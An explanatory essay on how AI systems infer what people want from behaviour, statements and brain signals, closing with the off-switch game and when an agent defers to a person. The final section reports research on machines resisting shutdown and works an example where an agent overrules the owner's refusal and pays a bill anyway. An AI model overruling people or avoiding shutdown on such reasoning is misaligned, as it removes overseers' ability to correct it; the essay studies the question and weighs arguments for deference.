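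The problem also affects systems that imitate experts. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained to predict their diagnoses will learn some of those errors, even though the hospital wants it to reproduce their best judgement.

Systems can still learn from behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* recommends comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end, because a large difference is a sign that clicks are misleading. It also recommends surveying a small number of people and using their answers to correct how the system interprets the behaviour of many. If 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes do not, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without asking each customer.

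### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a feed built on inferred preferences gives people what they say they want. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers collected the ten posts that the algorithm would have shown first to each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

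Overall, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, so this is a very small difference.) But they rated its political posts lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. For political posts, then, what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted.

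The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten posts each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, so a real feed of this kind might look different.

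This study has the opposite problem to the lottery experiment, because it judges what people want by what they say. Participants may have said they did not want angry political posts because that is the respectable answer. The version published in 2025 offers some evidence that does not depend on their answers being sincere. At a workshop, 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank posts can make users more likely to stay with a platform. If so, what people say they want can predict their long-term behaviour better than their clicks do.

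A later audit suggests which kinds of behaviour mislead about what people want. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts on X. A negative correlation means that the posts tended to express values the users ranked lower.

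| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from the accounts they followed | 0.30 |
| Posts that the algorithm promoted | −0.15 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 for Democrats, 0.22 for Republicans |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans |

People followed, liked and reposted what fitted their values, but often replied to posts that did not, perhaps to argue. According to code that Twitter released in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that counts angry replies as interest will show people more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues have not shown that the weight given to replies causes the mismatch, and their data on likes, reposts and replies come from only 149 people.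 Still, the results suggest that a system could infer people's values much better from some actions than from others.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Better data and closer attention to deliberate actions would improve inferences, but there is a limit to what behaviour can show. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this mathematically. They divide the explanation of someone's behaviour into what the person wants, called the reward function *R*, and how the person turns wants into actions, called the planner *P*. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Together they produce the behaviour:

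behaviour = P(R)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour and has to infer both what the person wants and the planner, meaning the process that turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching for longer would not help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

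Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same facts by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. Among the simplest explanations are absurd ones, such as that people want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. And every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person has the reverse of those wants and is perfectly bad at satisfying them:

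(−P)(−R) = P(R)

A chess player who wins every game might want to win and play well, or might want to lose and be very bad at losing. Both explanations fit the player's record because the second reverses both the goal and the player's skill at pursuing it, and the two reversals cancel out.

The proof covers only languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it down. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones. Their result does not rule out knowing what other people want. People read one another fairly well, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions about what is rational and which wants are likely. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system would need some of them too,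 because it could not get them from observation alone.

### Scrolling until 2 a.m.

Suppose a man watches short videos on his phone until 2 a.m. most nights, and says he wants to be asleep by midnight. Each extra video gives him 1 unit of pleasure now and makes him more tired tomorrow. He watches another if the pleasure is greater than the tiredness, multiplied by the weight he gives to tomorrow:

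pull of the next video = pleasure now − (weight on tomorrow × tiredness tomorrow)

Two explanations fit what he does:

| | Tiredness per video | Weight on tomorrow | Pull of the next video |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to scroll and plans well | 0.8 | 1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| He wants to sleep and plans badly | 2 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

If he plans well, each video is worth the tiredness it causes, and an app that offers him another benefits him. If he plans badly, the tiredness from each video is twice as bad as the video is good, and he would be better off if the phone switched itself off. His scrolling depends only on the weight multiplied by the tiredness, which is 0.8 in both cases, so a record of every video he has ever watched at night would not show which explanation is right.

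A choice made in advance might show what a person wants. Suppose that at three in the afternoon, a phone offers a man a lock that will close a video app at midnight. The pleasure of an extra video and the tiredness it causes are now both in the future, so if he has present bias, he discounts them equally. With a discount factor of 0.4, a pleasure of 1 and a tiredness of 2, the video is worth 0.4 × (1 − 2) = −0.4 to him, and he takes the lock. If he has no present bias and the tiredness is only 0.8, the video is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and he declines.

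But this test works only if his afternoon choice is a better guide to what he wants than his midnight one. Someone could insist that he really wants to scroll and plans badly in the afternoon, when he forgets how much he enjoys it. His behaviour at the two times fits both views. The video-platform model relies on the same assumption, because it treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones. Most people would accept that assumption in his case, particularly if he regrets the late nights every morning, but it is a judgement about which of his choices should count.

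It would be simpler to ask him the next day, "At one o'clock, did you still want to be watching?" His answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires assuming that people usually mean what they say when they are calm and have no reason to lie. He might say he wanted to sleep just because that sounds more sensible. A follow-up question, such as whether he would like the lock tonight, would discourage this, because keeping up an untrue answer would mean getting a lock he didn't want.

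Examining how a person reaches a decision could also help in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better cards. The steps of her reasoning would show which motive she had, but only to an observer who knew what each step meant. Brain recordings pose the same difficulty because the signals for "money" and "Bob" are not labelled.

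### When each source is the better evidence

Past behaviour is the better evidence when a person has made many similar choices with time to think and no strong temptation, especially if the trade-off is hard to describe. Attitudes to risk are one example, and the balance between price, comfort and travel time when booking a flight might be another. The system should also not have steered those choices.

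What people say is better evidence than what they do when the behaviour was quick or compulsive, when they regret it afterwards, or when something has changed that the record of their behaviour does not cover. Chen's results suggest that statements about a particular case are more useful than general ones. Statements are also more reliable when the person has no need to impress anyone.

Stated and inferred preferences can also correct each other. As with the drafted advance directives, an AI could write a rule based on someone's past choices and let them correct it. People would not have to put their preferences into words themselves, but could still reject a pattern they regard as a bad habit.

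In the case of the roofer's bill, the owner's payment history is reasonable evidence that she usually likes to pay on time. But her "Don't send it" is about this invoice, and she may have said it because of a leak that the history doesn't show. Even leaving aside her right to decide, her answer is better evidence of what she wants than the agent's inference.

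## What happens when a machine acts on brain signals that come before awareness?

In the roofer's case, the agent inferred what the owner wanted from her past behaviour. A brain-computer interface could give it more immediate evidence by reading her brain activity just before she answers. Paralysed volunteers already control computers with implanted interfaces, and one found that hers sometimes acted before she meant it to.

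### The piano that played itself

Nancy Smith enjoyed playing the piano until a car crash in 2008 paralysed her from the neck down. Years later, she received a brain implant in a clinical trial and could play an on-screen keyboard by imagining pressing the keys. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that she managed simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". But she said the keys "just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it", as if the system knew the tune.

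Most implanted interfaces record from the motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles. Smith also had electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, a region further back that helps to plan movements. In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied when neurons there become active, using recordings from Smith, whom they call N.S., and a man with a similar spinal injury. Their first experiment repeated Libet's clock task, but before the clock started, a screen told the participant whether to shrug the shoulder or squeeze the hand. Both participants could still shrug, but they could only attempt the squeeze.

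Activity in the parietal neurons rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge to move. A decoder, the program that turns brain activity into commands, could therefore detect a coming movement before the person was aware of wanting to make it.

Aflalo and colleagues also tested whether this activity was more closely tied to the urge or to the movement. The interval between the two varied from trial to trial, so they aligned each neuron's recordings to one event and then the other to see which made the trials more alike. For every type of neuron, the activity either matched the movement better or matched both equally well. It therefore seems to be part of preparing the movement rather than the feeling of intending it. This conclusion is tentative, because a muscle sensor times a movement more precisely than a person reading a clock can time an urge.

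### Tracing the activity to an earlier choice

Smith's neurons first responded when the screen named the movement, several seconds before she felt the urge to move. The later rise in activity, just before the urge, continued a pattern that began with this first response. This complicates the early-decision account, which holds that her brain had committed to moving before she knew. Aflalo and colleagues suspected that all of this activity depended on her having agreed to do the task.

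To test this, the researchers let Smith decide privately before each trial whether to take part. She had to decide before a beep that sounded 1.5 seconds before the screen named the movement, so she didn't yet know which movement it would be. If she opted out, she just watched the clock until the trial ended. She took part in about 65 per cent of the 286 trials.

When Smith had chosen to take part, her neurons responded to the name of the movement and prepared for it. When she had opted out, this response was absent or faded quickly. Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the activity before the urge carries out an earlier choice rather than replacing it. They compare it to reaching for a cup of coffee, where a person consciously wants the coffee and the brain works out which muscles to use without them noticing.

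This supports Mele's point that Libet's students had consciously agreed to move before any urge arrived. But the researchers could not tell from the brain activity before the screen named the movement whether Smith had decided to take part. They suggest that other brain regions handle such choices. Their results therefore cannot show whether brain activity also preceded her awareness of that decision, and they had only her word that she had made it before the beep. She had also decided only to move at some point, without choosing when.

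A third experiment is harder to fit with the coffee comparison. Smith moved her shoulder, thumb or index finger whenever she liked, choosing each movement on the spot and trying to be unpredictable. Information about her next movement appeared in the recordings at about the time she was making the current one. When the gap between movements was long, the information appeared at least 1.9 seconds before the next movement. The result held after the researchers removed activity related to the current movement.

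But they did not ask Smith when she had chosen each movement, so she may sometimes have known what she would do next. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that the finding might explain what happened at the piano, since someone who knows a tune can be preparing the next note while playing the current one.

### Making the decoder wait

A simple decoder learns what brain activity looks like when the person is resting and when they are moving. It then compares each new recording with both patterns and picks the closer one. Aflalo and colleagues measured how close Smith's brain activity came to setting off a movement:

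relative distance = (D_rest − D_move)/(D_rest + D_move)

D_rest is the distance from the resting pattern and D_move is the distance from the moving pattern, both adjusted for how much the signals normally vary. The result lies between −1 and 1, and when it rises above zero, the decoder produces a movement.

After the name of a movement appeared on the screen, the average activity moved about halfway from the resting pattern to this boundary and stayed there. Activity during planning was similar enough to activity during movement that the decoder misclassified it. With invented numbers, activity at a distance of 1 from rest and 3 from moving gives (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, and the device stays still. If a fluctuation changes the distances to 2.2 and 1.8, the result is 0.1, and the device moves although the person is still waiting.

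The researchers gave the decoder extra categories for activity such as planning, so that it no longer had to label everything as rest or movement. They also used a hidden Markov model, which estimates the brain's current state from both the latest recording and the states that probably came before. With these changes, the decoder mostly did not signal movement until the time Smith intended to move.

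The researchers tested this on recordings they had already made, not while Smith was controlling a device. The new decoder also relied on the timing of the laboratory task, in which planning always followed an instruction and lasted a fairly predictable time. That timing would be less regular when someone plays the piano or works in a kitchen.

Still, the result weakens the argument from unconscious decisions. Aflalo and colleagues point out that the timing of a device's output relative to the user's intention can become "an algorithm design choice". A device connected to the same brain can act early or wait, so someone has to decide which is better. Here the researchers used Smith's conscious intention to move as the standard, and counted movements that came before it as errors.

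It is sometimes better for an interface to act without waiting for a conscious intention. Aflalo and colleagues note that practised typists do not think about each keystroke, so an interface that waited for a conscious intention before every letter would be maddening. But the same typist might want the interface to wait for one before sending a message.

Synchron, which makes implanted brain interfaces, faces a similar choice. According to Scientific American, its researchers have found, in unpublished work, a brain signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. The device can detect the mistake slightly before the user notices it. Correcting it automatically would save time, but the machine would be acting on the user's behalf. Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, asks whether such a feature might one day act without the user's consent.

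Matt Angle, who runs a rival company, describes a dial between speed and agency. He wonders whether people who hand over some control will feel that an action is not theirs, or come to feel that they wanted it all along. The second possibility is more worrying for oversight. Users who wrongly feel that they intended an action, as participants in Wegner's "I Spy" experiment did, have no reason to correct the machine's mistake.

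### Motor cortex and the felt intention

Results from the motor cortex look different. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with a 27-year-old man who could not move his hands after a spinal injury. An implant with 96 electrodes detected when he intended to close his hand, and electrical stimulation of his forearm then closed it. He squeezed a ball, heard a tone 300 milliseconds later, and used a clock like Libet's to report when he had intended the movement, when he had moved or when the tone had sounded.

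Because a computer linked his brain to his hand, Noel and colleagues could separate intending from moving. They sometimes closed his hand when he had not intended to close it, and sometimes left it still when he had. On trials with an intention and no movement, the average firing in his motor cortex began to rise 14 milliseconds after he reported forming the intention. They put the uncertainty at about 120 milliseconds either way. On this measure, the brain activity and the felt intention came at about the same time.

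The decoder, however, combined signals from all the electrodes and distinguished intended from unintended movements about 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved. The man typically reported his intention about 600 milliseconds before the movement. A machine using all these signals could therefore have detected his intention about half a second before he was aware of it.

He also reported his movements as happening about 455 milliseconds earlier than they did. If he misdated his intentions by the same amount, he felt them later than he reported, and even the average firing started well before them. As with Libet's W times, nobody can check whether he misdated them. Noel and colleagues suggest that his injury or his years of practice with the interface may have shifted his sense of time, and they stress that their findings come from one person.

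The two studies do not contradict each other. Parietal neurons help plan movements, so they should become active earlier than the motor cortex. But whether a device waits for its user also depends on which features of the signal the decoder uses and how much evidence it needs before it acts, so placing electrodes in the motor cortex is not enough to guarantee that the device will wait.

### Brain responses as feedback for AI

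Smith and the man with the ball were trying to control something, but some researchers want AI systems to learn from brain responses that people do not produce on purpose. Their studies mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp without surgery.

KAIST, a South Korean technical university, announced one such system in September 2026. Sang Wan Lee's group and Microsoft Research Asia call it Neural Value Alignment. They recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks, and looked for prediction errors, the brain's responses to events that differ from what it expected. The signals differed depending on what the AI got wrong:

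- A **reward prediction error** appeared when the AI had misunderstood the person's goal.
- A **state prediction error** appeared when the AI had the right goal but pursued it in an unexpected way.

The owner's brain should produce the first signal if she did not want to pay the roofer at all, and the second if she wanted to pay but the agent used the wrong bank account. The researchers trained a program to recognise these signals, and designed an AI that looks for a new goal after the first and a new method after the second. In simulations, this AI adapted faster than existing approaches when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain feedback was missing.

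KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the accuracy of the decoding, and its evidence for the correction step comes from simulations. It therefore shows that the idea could work if the signals are good enough, but not how often an AI would read a real user correctly.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a system that steers image generation. Ten healthy people each judged 130 images. For each one, they read a description, looked at an AI-generated picture of it for three seconds, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They then rated the same image again, and the researchers dropped trials where the two answers differed.

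The best decoder predicted these ratings with 80.7 per cent accuracy, using activity from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. For a balanced choice between two answers, this accuracy gives about 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit from the button press.

In the finished system, a person looks at an image while the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, an AI model criticises the image, rewrites the prompt and generates another. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, users found 65 per cent of the first images satisfactory and 92 per cent of the final ones. With an older model, Stable Diffusion XL, the figures were 3 and 28 per cent.

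The brain signals may contribute little to these gains. The gains are measured against the first image, and the AI model that rewrites the prompt can detect errors in a picture without any EEG. If the prompt asks for seven ice cubes and the picture shows five, another attempt will probably help regardless of the user's brain activity. Zhang and colleagues argue that steady improvement over five rounds rules out mere repetition as the cause, but repeated criticism by a capable model could also produce that improvement.

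*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a check that would help. Its method shuffles the EEG recordings, so that the system receives brain activity from the wrong occasion. If performance stays the same, the brain signal was not responsible. The paper also defines the gain from EEG separately for each decision:

gain = prediction error without EEG − prediction error with EEG

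A system can gain on average from reading brain signals and still do worse on many individual decisions. An owner would take little comfort in that average gain if her agent misread her about the $900.

Zhang and colleagues designed their interface for people who cannot easily speak or move, including some with motor neurone disease. Even a noisy yes-or-no signal could be valuable to them. But the researchers tested people who could press a button, and used the time of the press to choose which stretch of brain activity to analyse. That timing would not be available for a user who cannot press a button.

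### A preference, a surprise or an alarm?

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using reward signals in the brain as "direct expressions of preference" when training AI models, alongside people's ordinary ratings. It calls this reinforcement learning from the human brain. Whether the signals express preferences directly depends on what they mean.

A surprise tells the machine that something unexpected happened. An alarm tells it that something may be wrong or important. A preference is a person's attitude to the options, such as wanting the bill unpaid. The studies come closest to these as follows:

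| Study | What the decoder distinguished | Accuracy | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | Wrong method from wrong goal | Not given | Surprise for the method, alarm for the goal |
| Zhang and colleagues | Satisfied from unsatisfied | 81% | Preference about one image |
| *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* | Moral from neutral words | 78% | Alarm |
| *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* | False from true statements | 66% | Alarm |
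| *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* | Moral agreement from disagreement | Could not distinguish them | None |

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) analysed data from 13 students, chosen because they held egalitarian views on topics such as racism and women's rights. The students watched news clips and then read comments one word at a time. The researchers had written half the comments to match the students' views and half to offend them. The students reported their opinion of each comment by pressing a button. A decoder reading their brain signals could tell when a word was morally charged, but not whether the reader agreed. A chatbot with this decoder would know that a comment about women's rights mattered to its user, but not which side the user was on.

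Prediction errors also differ from preferences in theory. In the standard account of learning from rewards, the error is:

reward prediction error = value of what happened − value expected

Suppose the owner expects to owe $900 and the agent gets the bill reduced to $700. She is surprised and delighted, so a system that treated every surprise as a complaint would undo a good result. Now suppose the agent has ignored her wishes so often that she expects it to pay the roofer anyway. When it does, the error is close to zero because she expected the payment, even though she still objects to it. A machine that relied on this signal would be least likely to detect objections from users who had given up on it.

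The satisfaction decoder comes closer to detecting a preference because it learned from people's own ratings. For the same reason, it does not support premise 4, which says that a machine can know what people want better than they do. Zhang and colleagues scored the decoder against what people said and counted it as wrong when the two disagreed. The early signal is also weak evidence of a judgement before awareness, since people had been looking at the image for up to three seconds and nobody asked when they had made up their minds.

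An accurate reading of displeasure has the same limit as Harari's anger monitor. The owner might feel sudden dismay as $900 leaves her account and still want to pay the roofer.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose an agent gets 95 of every 100 actions right, and a decoder correctly classifies 80 per cent of both its good and its bad actions. The decoder will catch four of the five mistakes, but it will also flag 19 good actions, so only 4 of its 23 alarms will be genuine. An agent that reversed itself at each alarm would do more harm than good. One that paused and asked could still catch the four mistakes, though it would also ask 19 unnecessary questions.

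An experiment with a simulated learner suggests that such signals can help in moderation. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a program learning to control a robot arm received a reward for completing its task, plus feedback based on the probability that a human observer saw its action as a mistake. It succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the brain feedback, 37 per cent with the feedback at a weight of 0.3, and 14 per cent at a weight of 0.5. Results varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain, but they fit what one would expect of a noisy signal, which can help at a low weight but interfere with learning the task at a higher one.

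### Rules on brain data and hidden influence

European law already addresses one way of bypassing awareness. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones, if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

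The ban concerns influencing people, so it does not cover every machine that reads brain activity before awareness. Smith's piano acted on signals she had not noticed, but it changed when a note sounded and did not distort her decisions. The case would be different if the owner's agent detected that she was leaning towards refusing the bill and, to make her approve it, flashed an image too briefly for her to notice. Even then, a regulator would have to show that significant harm was at least likely, which might be difficult for a $900 bill that she arguably owes.

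Privacy laws cover the reading of brain signals more directly, but they have a gap. Scientific American reports that Chile and four US states legally protect direct recordings of nerve activity. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany fear that this is not enough, because companies can combine brain recordings with other data and sell the conclusions. A law might protect a headset's recording but not the inference that its wearer is anxious or supports a particular party. A 2024 analysis of 30 companies that sell such devices found that nearly all had complete control over the data their users provided.

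Brain foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on large collections of brain recordings. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), including Farahany, argue that such data deserve stronger protection than text or images because they come from people's bodies and researchers have historically collected them under strict clinical and research rules. Farahany and other colleagues have also proposed that developers of brain-computer interfaces should owe their users a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the user's best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. This duty would bear on the choice Synchron faces because it would apply to what a device does as well as to who sees the data.

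International guidance is broader and weaker. The draft of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) asks member states to apply its principles through whatever laws or other measures they need, so its force depends on what each country does. Some scholars have called for new human rights, known as neurorights, to protect the mind. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* notes that this campaign has lost momentum and that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new human rights from its website.

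The most recent advice comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. In its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim. It is concerned with the whole system of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices that collect and reuse brain data. The group warns that such systems could infer hidden mental states and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback, though it acknowledges that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed.

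*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations. One would extend EU data protection to inferences drawn from brain data, which would close the gap that worries Ienca and Farahany. Another would protect people from disproportionate control when others use these data or inferences in decisions with serious consequences. The other three are for responsible development, more public expertise and a review of existing EU law. None of the five covers how long an interface should wait for its user, so the engineers who build the decoders and the regulators who approve medical devices still largely decide this.

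## When should an AI follow what a person says over what it infers?

The owner's "Don't send it" is better evidence about whether to send the roofer $900 than her payment history is. In other cases, an AI agent may have better evidence than the person's answer, and its inferences will improve. The agent needs a rule for when its inference conflicts with what the person says. One approach is to calculate when waiting for the person's decision gives a better result than acting on an estimate.

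### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would do better to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to get the best result for a person but is unsure what the person wants. It has three options:

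- **Act at once**, so that the person has no chance to intervene.
- **Propose the action and wait.** The person then allows it or switches the robot off.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth zero.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action as a random draw that the person knows and the robot does not. Suppose that paying the roofer is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. For her agent, acting at once is worth:

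0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If she always judges correctly, she allows the payment when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. The extra 3 comes from the bad payments she prevents.

Now suppose she judges correctly with probability *q*. She allows a good payment with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so waiting is worth:

0.7 × *q* × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 3

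| How often she is right (*q*) | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 4 |
| 90% | 6 | 4 |
| 70% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

Waiting is better whenever *q* is above 0.7. The calculation doesn't depend on when her decision began, so the early-decision account could be entirely correct without changing any number in the table. If her answer is right nine times out of ten, *q* is 0.9, even if her brain settles on it half a second before she notices. Tossing a coin gives a *q* of 0.5, even though she does it in full awareness.

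Her answer matters because it depends on the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot gains nothing by leaving itself open to a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, because lightning is as likely to prevent a good action as a bad one.

### Confident machines and poor judges

The 0.7 in the example is the agent's own confidence that the payment is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting beats acting only if the person is right more often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 95 per cent confident will defer only to someone who is right more than 95 per cent of the time, and an agent that is certain what a person wants will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

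Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a very poor judge of how well the car is doing it. Most people would agree, but the same reasoning applies to any adult whom a machine rates as a poor enough judge. Under Harari's version of the argument from unconscious decisions, that includes most adults.

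Larger possible losses make deference more attractive. If a good action gains *G* with probability *p* and a bad one loses *L*, waiting beats acting when:

*q*/(1 − *q*) > *pG*/((1 − *p*)*L*)

With *p* at 0.95 and equal stakes, the right-hand side is 19, and the person has to be right 95 per cent of the time. If the loss would be ten times the gain, the right-hand side falls to 1.9, and 66 per cent is enough. So even a confident agent has reason to ask before doing something that could go very badly.

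These formulas assume that people wrongly allow and wrongly stop actions equally often, but people answering permission prompts mostly err by allowing actions they should stop. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command. Suppose the owner stops that share of bad payments and 1 in 100 good ones. Waiting for her answer is then worth 4.3, slightly more than the 4 from acting at once, so even an inattentive overseer adds something. Her refusals are much more informative than her approvals. Approval raises the chance that a payment is good from 70 to 73 per cent, while refusal lowers it to 15 per cent, because someone who refuses so rarely usually has a reason.

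A designer could try to make a machine defer to people by making it less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this works, but that a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants also produces less value. This loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

Another limitation of their model, which matters a great deal for premise 4, is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself. An agent with years of payment records or a brain-activity sensor has such sources. Once inference is good enough, the same mathematics that supports deference today could justify overruling people.

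### Disobeying for the person's benefit

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that hears a person's order before choosing what to do. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, combines it with earlier orders, and takes the action that looks best. They proved that if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of the person is accurate, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys, because an obedient robot carries out every mistaken order.

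Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that paying is good for the owner, and knows that she is right 90 per cent of the time. She refuses. The chance that paying is good is now:

(0.95 × 0.1)/(0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

On these numbers the agent would pay the roofer. It would have asked her, taken her answer seriously as evidence, and overruled her.

The proof depends heavily on the model being accurate. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a list of features that might matter to the person. A robot whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that simply followed orders. If the list left out features that mattered, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than the one following orders.

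This can happen with the roofer's bill if the agent's model includes the amount, the due date and the owner's past payments, but nothing about the quality of the work. Because the agent can't take the leak into account, it attributes her refusal to pay to poor judgement. Every justified complaint then lowers its estimate of her judgement and makes it less likely to listen to the next one.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. A robot that looks for the preferences that best explain a single order can nearly always find some, so it should nearly always agree with that order. Their robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks how often it would have agreed with each one if it had seen only that order. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test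 when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but "err on the side of obedience" until then. Its models concern a single person with fixed preferences, so the results provide little evidence about people whose wishes change.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes gets the best result by avoiding shutdown, because the person would be deciding without some of the facts. Sharing information doesn't always solve this. When the two can exchange only a limited amount, communication can make the machine defer less. The military officer who approves a target without knowing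 why the system chose it is similarly deciding without some of the facts.

### Deferring because it is her decision

In all these models, the machine defers because the person's answer improves the result, so it stops deferring when it becomes the better judge. If the person's choice has authority, the machine also has a reason to comply that does not depend on how accurate the person is.

Adding authority to the off-switch game is harder than it looks. One could subtract a penalty *c* whenever the agent pays without her permission. Acting at once would then be worth 4 − *c*, and waiting would be better when:

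*q* > 0.7 − *c*/10

With a penalty of 5, the agent would defer even if she were right only 21 per cent of the time. But if the payment were worth +100 or −100, the same penalty would lower the threshold only from 70 to 65 per cent, so her authority would count for less as the stakes rose.

Alternatively, once she says no, the agent may no longer pay, so it does not calculate whether paying would be better. This is close to Raz's view of commands. The agent's estimate still matters for what it tells her and whether it asks her to reconsider.

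A further reason for deference is that a machine's confidence may be misplaced. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident, but payments like this one are good for the owner only 60 per cent of the time. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, the choice looks like this:

| | Acting on its own judgement | Letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent's estimate | 9 | 8.5 |
| In fact | 2 | 5 |

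If the agent's confidence is justified, letting her decide loses 0.5 per payment. If it is misplaced to this extent, letting her decide gains 3. With these numbers, always deferring to her gives the better average result when the chance of such overconfidence exceeds one in seven. This argument assumes that machines can be wrong without detecting it, but not that human judgement is excellent.

### What developers prescribe

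Anthropic relies on this last argument in its instructions for its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that imperfect training could give a model harmful values or mistaken views, and that people need to be able to find and correct them. It asks Claude not to undermine people with proper authority to check it, for example when they tell it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. It distinguishes this from blind obedience and from doing whatever an individual user asks.

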